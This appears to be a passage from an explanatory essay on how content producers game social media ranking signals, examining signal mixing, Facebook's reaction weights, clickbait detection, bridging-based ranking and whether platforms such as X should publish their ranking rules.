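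Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that a new channel can do harm even at a small weight if it gives more influence to people with extreme opinions. In one example, distortion rises from 0.017 to 0.022 when the new channel gets 11% of the weight. A platform could have a similar problem if it added a signal that came mainly from a small group of angry users.

### When the cost of gaming doesn't rise

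The case for mixing signals depends on each further increase in a signal taking more effort or money than the last. That is plausible for clicks gained by rewriting titles, because the first rewrite may attract many more clicks and the tenth hardly any. It is less plausible for bought likes, if a seller charges the same for the tenth thousand as for the first.

When each signal costs a fixed amount per unit to raise, a producer will put all their effort into the one that adds most to the score per dollar. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) study this case in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, using loan applicants who can pay to raise features of their application. Some features reflect real creditworthiness, while others can be raised without it. If raising the feature that adds most to the score per dollar makes applicants more creditworthy, the bank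 can simply judge them by the true standard of creditworthiness. If it doesn't, applicants will game the score.

The table compares the two kinds of cost for the click and the survey. The second column uses the formula above, and the third shows how much one unit of spending adds to the score if clicks always cost 1 per unit and the survey always costs 9. These two columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

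| Weights on clicks and survey | Inflation with rising costs | Score per unit of spending with constant costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.111 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

With constant costs, a weight of 0.1 on clicks and 0.9 on the survey still does slightly better than the survey alone, but the platform has much less room for error. If it gave clicks a weight of 0.2, producers would ignore the survey and get almost twice as much for their money as they would under the survey alone. A platform could easily make this mistake because gaming costs are hard to estimate.

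### When one trick raises several signals

Mixing also fails if a single trick raises all the signals. Suppose two signals each have a gaming cost of 1 and a weight of 0.5. If each needs its own trick, inflation is 0.5, half what it would be with one signal. If one trick raises both by the same amount and takes no more effort than raising one, inflation is 1, and the platform gains nothing by adding the second signal.

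Outrage seems to raise several engagement signals at once. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Mexican front-page news on Facebook in which articles with more emotional reactions also had more reshares. An increase of two standard deviations in "angry" reactions went with 21% more reshares, the strongest link of the four reactions listed. They also cite a study of Facebook and Twitter in which posts about political opponents were shared about twice as often as posts about the author's own side. These are correlations, and important news may cause both anger and sharing, but they suggest that producers don't need a separate trick for each of comments, shares and reactions.

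Another reason for a platform to mix signals is that good work can raise several at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a student whose grade combines a test and homework. In a simple version, an hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework. Studying raises either mark more slowly, but matching an hour of it on both would take 40 minutes of cheating and another 40 of copying. If the two marks have equal weight, studying adds 2 points an hour to the grade, while cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for more than two-thirds of the grade, cheating on it raises the grade faster than studying.

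Whether a mix of signals can induce the desired effort depends on whether producers could raise every signal by at least as much in less time through some combination of other activities. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if they can't, some weighted sum of the signals will induce that effort. If they can, no scoring rule in which higher signals never reduce the score will do so. A platform that has chosen the wrong signals therefore can't fix the problem with a more complicated formula of this kind.

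We can apply this to Ben, using invented rates. Improving his video raises comments, shares and favourable survey answers by 2 an hour each. Asking for any one of them raises only that one, by 3 an hour. Provoking outrage raises comments and shares by 2.5 each but does nothing for the survey:

| What Ben spends an hour on | Score if comments and shares count half each | Score if all three signals count a third each |
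|---|---|---|
| Improving the video | 2 | 2 |
| Asking for comments | 1.5 | 1 |
| Asking for shares | 1.5 | 1 |
| Asking for favourable answers | 0 | 1 |
| Provoking outrage | 2.5 | 1.67 |

If the proxy counts only comments and shares, Ben can raise both as much with 48 minutes of outrage as with an hour of work on the video, so no weights would persuade him to improve it. Adding the survey solves the problem because outrage doesn't raise survey scores. Ben can game the survey faster than he can earn a good score, but the survey still works because gaming it would take a second trick. Adding another signal that outrage raises, such as angry reactions, wouldn't help.

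The model has one agent, and the designer knows how quickly each activity raises each signal. Real producers differ in what they are good at. Ahmadi and colleagues describe later work that extended the model to agents who differ in how quickly their activities raise each signal, and found that non-linear scores can then achieve more than weighted sums.

### What happened when Facebook changed its weights

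Facebook gave high weights to several signals that outrage can raise. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports, based on internal documents, that in 2017 Facebook's ranking began counting each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing a reaction took an extra step, so it indicated a stronger response than a like.

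Facebook's weights were well spread by the dilution formula. If all six buttons were equally hard to game and each needed its own trick, the mix would have been inflated 0.186 times as much as a single button, close to the minimum of 0.167. But the formula doesn't account for what a signal means. Some people pressed "angry" because they disliked a post, as Mark Zuckerberg had publicly suggested they could, and Facebook then showed them more posts like it.

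In January 2018, Facebook announced a change intended to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the point system Facebook used to measure success. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected.

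Comments are the most expensive signal to buy, but a weight of 30 can more than offset their price. At the prices Surfshark found in August 2026, a dollar buys 40 to 100 likes, which would have been worth 40 to 100 points. It buys about 3.5 Facebook comments, which would have been worth about 105 points if Facebook had counted them as significant. Producers could also get comments for free. Merrill and Oremus report that until 2020 a single-character comment counted as much as 15 likes, and that people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

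The change partly achieved what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But many of the users the company surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse.

Producers said the new ranking rewarded conflict. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post listing things that "almost all white people" were supposedly guilty of saying. The post had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals struggled. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed would have had reason to complain in any case, because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

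Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed to try to avoid such attacks, but added that "you use what works".

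Outside data support only part of this account. Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender analyzed Polish parties' posts, according to a Washington Post story carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018.

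Batorski looked only at official pages, but much of the parties' fighting took place on pages not formally linked to them. The party that reported the shift to 80% is also unnamed. The data are therefore better evidence that the rewards changed than that parties changed their posts in response. Parties may also have blamed Facebook for attacks they would have made anyway.

Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018 and then to one and a half in 2020. That September it set the weight to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each. Removing the angry signal improved the mix. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were just as active. But the head of social media for Confederation, a far-right Polish party whose emotional posts did well, said in 2021 that the party hadn't noticed much of an effect.

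Weighted sums are also vulnerable to extreme values. The documents show that Facebook set no upper limit on a post's score. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few scored as high as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but that made no practical difference to a post so far ahead. Capping each signal's contribution would prevent one extreme value from overwhelming the rest.

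In 2021 Facebook went further and, according to its statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. News publishers' incentives also changed again. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing reactions to news posts with reactions to posts from organisations such as Walmart and the NFL, whose posts a policy aimed at news shouldn't affect.

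### A test of better weights

Milli and colleagues used Facebook data to test whether better weights could have improved what users saw. Their dataset contains counts of each reaction to about 70 million links that people shared publicly on Facebook at least 100 times between 2017 and 2022. They ranked the most-viewed links from 2017 in three ways. The first used Facebook's weights of 1 for a like and 5 for everything else. The second weighted each reaction by its value-faithfulness. The third used the weights their theorem recommends for users, which account for noise as well as value-faithfulness.

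The researchers had no survey answers, so they assumed that people valued the links they "loved", and measured the value-faithfulness of the other reactions by how closely each correlated with "love". They calculated the weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. The theorem's weights produced more value by this measure than either alternative. The top-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from more reliable websites, although the weights weren't designed to achieve that.

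The results for misinformation and reliability are stronger evidence than the result for value, which depends on the assumption about "love". They are also slightly surprising, because the theorem's weights relied most on "love" and "wow", and Facebook's staff had found "wow" to be more common on toxic posts and misinformation. The test may have overstated how well all three rankings perform, because it estimated how likely people were to react to each link using data from the same month it was ranking. A real platform would have to predict this in advance.

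The test did not measure how producers would respond. It ranked links that people had already shared under Facebook's weights, and a publisher who knew that "love" counted most could have asked readers to press the heart if they loved their mothers. Milli and colleagues argue that weights favouring unreliable websites would encourage people to create more of them, so the quality of the top links partly indicates producers' incentives. But links can look good under new weights because nobody has had a reason to game them yet.

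### Checking clicks against what happens next

In a weighted sum, a high value on one signal can make up for a low value on another. Ben's false title can still raise his video's total score even if the people who click rate it poorly. A platform could instead check whether the two signals are consistent, as Facebook did in 2014 to catch spam links.

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, turn this idea into a ranking rule using a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results how good each one is. Each producer first chooses a click rate through the title and thumbnail. The platform then recommends one item at a time and records whether the user clicks and, if so, a "post-click reward" such as a rating.

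The platform considers a certain click rate appropriate for each level of reward. In the paper's main example this is 1.1 times the average reward, so an item with an average reward of 0.5 should have a click rate of 0.55. The algorithm favours items that may have the highest reward, and permanently drops any item whose click rate is too high or too low by more than the uncertainty in the estimates of its click rate and reward can explain. This uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate.

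Suppose Ben's video has a reward of 0.5 and his false title gets a click rate of 0.8. With the paper's formulas and a period of 50,000 recommendations, the algorithm would typically drop him after about 1,700 recommendations. If he exaggerated only a little and got a click rate of 0.6, detection would take about 51,000 recommendations, so the period would end before he was caught.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that some exaggeration remains at equilibrium, but that the producers with the best items exaggerate very little. These producers have the most to lose, and they get the most recommendations, so the platform learns their items' click rates precisely. Producers of worse items can exaggerate more because the platform has less data on them.

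In simulations, four producers began with titles that everyone clicked on and adjusted them after every 50,000 recommendations. Under the new algorithm, the best producer's click rate moved close to the appropriate level, while the other three producers' rates stayed further above their appropriate levels. Under a standard algorithm, all four click rates stayed near 100%. The new algorithm did worse than the standard one at first, because it dropped all four producers for exaggerating and then chose among them at random, but it did better once they had adapted.

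No real producers took part, and the method assumes that they can't change the post-click reward. If the platform used watch time as the reward, Ben could promise footage at the end of the video, and the extra viewing would make his title look honest. The check therefore helps only if the second signal is harder to game than clicks. Survey answers would be a better choice, but few videos would get enough of them.

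Permanent removal also allows sabotage, which the model leaves out. Ben could pay for bots that click on Ana's video and leave at once, which would help her under an ordinary ranking by clicks. Here, the bots would raise her click rate but lower her average reward, and the algorithm could drop her for clickbait she never used.

### Counting approval from people who usually disagree

A platform can also check one group's approval against another's. This approach, called bridging-based ranking, favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing readers see two posts, and the platform scores each post by the lower of its two approval rates:

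| Post | Left-wing approval | Right-wing approval | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing politician | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Explanation of a new tax | 30% | 25% | 27.5% | 25% |

The attack scores higher on average approval, but the explanation scores much higher on the lower rate. A writer who makes the attack harsher might please more left-wing readers without improving its score. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the lower rate is a useful signal to add because the trick that raises comments and shares doesn't raise it. Adding it would also address a weakness of ranking tweets by what readers say they want, which left hostility towards the other side about the same.

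Cunningham and colleagues report two pieces of evidence that approval from both sides of a divide goes with quality. In 2020, an internal Facebook study found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side. People engaged less with bullying and more with helpful and respectful language. Twitter used a similar method in Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, in which users write corrections to tweets and other users rate the corrections. Twitter's researchers found that notes with support across the main divide scored higher for helpfulness and for correcting false information.

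Both findings are about quality, not how hard the score is to manipulate. The method should resist the simplest manipulation, since a thousand extra likes from Ben's fans won't help him if the fans all belong to the same group. He would need approval from the other group, and his fans could supply it only if they first convinced the platform that they belonged there. Automated accounts could do this by spending a few weeks rating other posts the way that group does. They would cost more than accounts that can be used immediately, but Ben might not need many. If only 20 right-wing readers had rated the attack and one had approved of it, five planted accounts would raise its approval from 5% to 24%, almost level with the explanation's.

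Blocking a post may be easier than promoting one, because either group can block it by withholding approval. If right-wing campaigners doubled the number of right-wing ratings on the tax explanation by adding only negative ones, its score would fall from 25% to 12.5%. They could do this without disguising which side they were on.

Producers could also respond by avoiding anything that divides people. A video of a sleeping puppy would probably do well with both groups, and so would a falsehood that both wanted to believe. An accurate report on a scandal might do badly because one party's supporters didn't want to hear it.

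## Does it help to hide the signal from producers?

Hiding the ranking rule makes gaming slower and more expensive, but mostly for small producers, because large ones can work out much of the rule by trial and error. A producer such as Ben could know four different things about a ranking:

| What Ben knows | Example | How easily the platform can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Which signals count | Replies count | Hard, because EU law requires platforms to disclose the main ones |
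| Their weights | A reply has ten times the weight of a like | Easy, unless someone leaks them |
| His own score on each signal | People watch his video for 48 seconds on average | Easy, but honest creators also use these figures |
| How his reach responds to a change | A shorter introduction brings 20% more views | Very hard, because he can see his views |

The law in the first row is the Digital Services Act. According to Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), it requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. It also lets approved researchers request data that the public can't see. So platforms in Europe can choose whether to publish their weights and how much to show creators, but they can't keep the whole rule secret.

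### Learning an unpublished rule

Suppose Ben wants to know whether shorter introductions bring more views. He could compare the reach of videos with short and long introductions, but views vary enormously for other reasons. If a typical video gets between about a third and three times the median number of views, he would need about 240 videos of each kind to detect a 20% increase in reach. At one video a week, that would take Ben more than nine years, while an agency with 100 channels that each post daily would need five days.

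Large effects are easier to find. A trick that doubled reach would show up after about 17 videos of each kind, which Ben could make in eight months. He can also learn from other people's videos where views and likes are public. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) similarly studied a ranking from the outside, estimating how commenting rates and undesirable activity relate to a post's rank in Reddit's r/popular feed.

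The political parties in Poland and Spain that complained to Facebook learned without a formal experiment that attacks on opponents did well. They could see the response to their own posts, and they had noticed the pattern by 2019, two years before Facebook's point values became public.

Secrecy can therefore widen the gap between producers who can game the signal easily and those who can't. In Milli and colleagues' contest ranked by clicks alone, Ana's better video came first 58% of the time when both producers had a gaming cost of 1. Suppose that hiding the rule raises Ana's cost to 4 but leaves Ben's at 1 because an agency runs his tests. Total gaming effort falls from 0.78 to 0.50, but Ana's chance of ranking first also falls, to 46%.

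If gaming doesn't harm the content, secrecy lowers the average value to the user from 0.79 to 0.73. If each unit of gaming lowers a video's value by 0.5, as in the earlier example, the average is 0.60 with secrecy and 0.59 without it, because the benefit of less gaming only slightly exceeds the harm to the ranking. Secrecy would help users more if it reduced Ben's gaming as much as Ana's, or if gaming did more damage to the content.

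### Uncertain weights

A platform could also try to make producers unsure which signal will matter. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study a worker with two tasks who knows which one takes less effort, while the employer doesn't. If the worker knows how the employer rewards each task, he concentrates on the easier one, which they call gaming. If he is risk-averse and doesn't know which task will earn more, he spreads his effort across both.

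As an invented example, suppose an hour of work adds 1.2 to Ben's likes or 1 to his survey answers, and he has ten hours. The platform either announces a weight of 1 on each signal, or secretly puts a weight of 2 on one of them, chosen by coin toss, and nothing on the other:

| How Ben spends the ten hours | Score if both weights are 1 | Score if only likes count | Score if only the survey counts | Average under the coin toss |
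|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on likes | 12 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| 5.5 on likes, 4.5 on the survey | 11.1 | 13.2 | 9 | 11.1 |

With published weights, Ben puts everything into likes. Under the coin toss, that plan still has the higher average, but half the time he gets nothing. If he depends on the income from each video, he may well accept a lower average to avoid that risk. The drawback of secrecy is that it exposes him to this new risk, but Ederer and colleagues identify conditions in which secrecy is still better for the employer.

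The result depends on the producer being risk-averse and unable to average out the risk, so it applies poorly to a large platform. If the weights stay fixed, producers can learn them. If the platform tosses the coin again for every video, someone who posts daily has about a 96% chance of doing better over a year by putting everything into likes. The uncertainty mainly affects producers who post rarely, who probably do less gaming.

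Bekavac and Mayer found an option in X's code, switched off by default, that multiplies the ranking weights by a random factor that varies by user and day. Even if X switched it on, it would create little risk for a producer with thousands of viewers, because the factors would average out across the audience. To make Ben cautious, the platform would have to use the same random weights for all his viewers.

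### When a clearer measure teaches the platform less

In *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2021) find that too much transparency can prevent learning, but they use "transparency" to mean how little random noise a signal contains, not how much producers know about it. In their model, an investor watches a startup's performance figures and decides whether to keep funding it. A good startup performs well on average, and a bad one can match it by paying to inflate its figures. A platform deciding whether to keep recommending a channel is in a similar position.

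Suppose a good channel gains an average of 10 points a day and a bad one gains none unless it cheats. If daily noise has a standard deviation of 20, the gap between them takes 16 days to reach twice the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. If the standard deviation is 5, it takes one day. In the first case, a bad channel could stop cheating for a week without being detected, but in the second it has to cheat almost constantly. The two channels' figures are then nearly identical, so the platform learns little from them.

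Ekmekci and colleagues prove that, as the noise disappears, the investor ends up no better off than with no information. Some noise helps the investor because the bad startup cheats less. The bad startup cheats most when it is about to lose its funding, so a sudden improvement often comes shortly before the funding ends. For a platform, a surge in engagement on a declining channel could be a reason for suspicion.

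The result requires an investor who can act quickly and a startup that cares about the future. If opportunities to withdraw funding are rare enough, the bad startup has less reason to cheat, and clearer figures help the investor. Platforms can change their recommendations at any time, so the assumption about speed fits them well. It is less clear that a bad channel can perfectly imitate a good one, since it can match clicks but probably not survey answers. The model supports acting on noisier data or acting more slowly. It gives little guidance on whether to publish a formula, because the startup in the model knows exactly how the investor uses the figures.

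### What secrecy costs

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) consider people who don't know how a decision-maker classifies them, as with credit scores, and who try to learn the rule in order to game it. They define the "price of opacity" as the extra error the decision-maker makes by keeping the rule secret. They give a condition under which this price is positive, and recommend publishing the rule in that case.

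Braverman and Garg's pass-mark example shows how secrecy can cause errors. A mark of 52 sorted everyone correctly only because deserving applicants with true scores of 50 or 51 knew to add the points they needed. If the mark is secret and applicants think it is 50, those two groups do nothing and fail. If applicants think it is 54, those two groups decide passing takes too much effort and also fail, while applicants with 52 or 53 add points they don't need.

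This happens because the decision-maker designed the rule for people who know it. A platform that retrains its ranker on recent data would partly adjust to what producers believe, and a ranking has no fixed pass mark. But a similar problem arises when only some producers know the rule. If Ana didn't know that clicks counted, she would have a 42% chance of ranking first, the same as if she had stopped gaming while Ben continued. Of the three theories, this one fits a large platform best, because producers there try to learn the rule instead of accepting the uncertainty.

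Secrecy may also lead creators to waste effort on guesswork. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* describes YouTube creators who "blindly attempt to appease algorithms" and argues that accurate information would help them. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier work in which creators who thought algorithms favoured provocative content changed what they made. It also sets out to test whether creators believe that replying to hateful comments helps their reach more than deleting them. If they do, they might leave such comments up for a reward that may not exist.

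This argument assumes that if creators didn't have to guess the rule, they would spend the time on better content. They would do so only if the published rule rewarded quality more than gaming. Otherwise, they would game it more efficiently. Immorlica and colleagues argue for publishing on the grounds that quality can rise when gaming takes less effort, but users in their main example are no better off.

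### What X has published

X has moved back and forth between publishing its weights and hiding them:

| Release | Weights | What else producers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply | Explicit boosts for paying subscribers |
| September 2025 | 30 weights listed, all set to a default of 0 | Which predictions enter the score |
| January 2026 | Withheld | 15 predicted actions |
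| May 2026 | Withheld | 19 predicted actions and a small trained model |
| August 2026 | Published: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply | Adjustments after the sum, and labels on some users' own accounts |

Producers could learn a good deal from the 2023 release. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the code multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else, so producers could see that a subscription bought reach. But the information soon became outdated. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that the file with the weights had already changed once since its release, and that platforms adjust such weights often. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the release highly redacted and incomplete.

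Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version, which contained about 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 places where the running system depended on something that X had left out, such as the ranking models and the real values of the weights. The release also included old code that no longer ran, with 36 references to settings such as the 2023 ranker's weights. A producer who assumed this code was still in use could have spent months tailoring posts to a rule that X had dropped.

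In January 2026, X published a new system in which a model similar to the one behind its Grok chatbot predicts how each viewer will react. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X withheld the weights "for security reasons". Users immediately posted advice based on the code, including a thread with more than 350,000 views that recommended conversation. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from the release and that much of it was no use to creators. Other researchers pointed out that X had not published the trained model or its training data.

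Elon Musk had promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land, but X's 15 May release still had no weights. Even so, *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* advised creators to answer replies to their own posts, because a reply that the author answered had carried the highest weight in 2023. X may have changed that weight since. Li and Gao (2026) note in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that when X published its weights again in August, an ordinary reply was worth 5, down from 13.5.

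### What the August weights told producers

X published far more on 13 August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes X's head of product, Keith Coleman, saying that people could run the ranker outside the company. Social Media Today reports that he also suggested people give an AI model the code and their own account data to find out what affects their posts. That could narrow the gap between Ana and an agency, since she wouldn't need an engineer to read the code.

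The weights were still easy to misread. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists a weight of 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for reporting it. On the day of the release, Malk told creators in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that a shared link was worth 40 likes and that one report could destroy a post. The next day, X added a note explaining that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have any effect.

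With invented probabilities for one viewer, the contributions might be:

| Predicted action | Weight | Chance | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.3% | 0.015 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.010 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 |

Likes contribute most here despite having the smallest weight. Raising the chance of a like from 5% to 6% adds as much as raising the chance of a copied link from 0.05% to 0.075%. Ben can't tell from the weights which increase is easier to achieve. He still has to find out how his posts affect viewers' behaviour and the model's predictions of it.

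Other details suggest more specific tricks that would not be obvious without the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other, so Ben could follow back everyone who follows him. X can also lift a post to around 15th or 16th place in a feed if it has fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. This helps newcomers, but someone could try to exploit it by running many small accounts.

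Some defences work even when everyone knows about them. According to Antipov, X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that these reports could still influence moderation or the model's training.

Publication also helps outsiders find faults. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. Exposure fell more when the ranker held back posts until the model predicted enough replies and quotes. If X adopted and published that rule, producers would have good reason to bait people into replying.

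No published study appears to have measured whether producers changed their posts after any of these releases. Most of the evidence is advice, such as Houghton's *X Opens Algorithm* (2026), which told musicians what the August code meant for videos, replies and links. Such advice shows that people pay attention to a release, but not that they act on it or gain reach by doing so. A study could compare how often creators asked people to copy a link before and after 13 August, using the same creators' posts on other platforms as a control. It would have to separate the effect of publication from the effect of any ranking changes X made at the same time.

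### What creators can see of each signal

Most platforms don't publish their weights, but they tell creators a lot about their scores. YouTube's dashboard has long shown how often people click on a thumbnail, how long they watch on average and at which moments they leave. TikTok and Instagram also show creators watch time. The dashboards differ, but the five signals compare roughly as follows:

| Signal | Can a creator see their own score? | Can rivals see it? |
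|---|---|---|
| Click | Usually | Often, as a public view count |
| Like | Yes | Often |
| Watch time | Usually, on a dashboard | No |
| Return visit | Sometimes for the creator's own channel, but not for the platform | No |
| Item-level survey | Rarely | No |

A detailed dashboard makes trials much faster. If Ben can see that viewers leave during his introduction, he doesn't need hundreds of videos to learn that it is too long. YouTube has also let creators test several thumbnails on the same video and reported which one earned the most watch time. Using the same video removes the differences between videos that slowed Ben's own experiment.

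X has begun letting a random group of accounts at least a year old use its "Under the Hood" tool to download a list of the labels that may have limited their reach over the past month, which other dashboards rarely include. The list could help an honest creator discover that X had wrongly treated a post as spam, but it could also help a spammer find out which posts had escaped detection. Monthly totals are less useful to the spammer than a label on each post would be.

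Return visits and survey answers are harder to game by trial and error because creators get little feedback on them. If they affect the ranking, Ben can still see their effect on his reach, but it is mixed with the effects of everything else in the ranking. Hiding these signals also hurts Ana, who may never learn that people finish her videos and feel they have wasted their time.

A platform could reduce this drawback by showing survey results for a whole channel instead of for each video. The margin of error would be about 30 percentage points for a video with ten answers, but about three points for a channel with 1,000. Ana could see whether viewers valued her work overall, while Ben would learn almost nothing about whether a trick in one video had worked.
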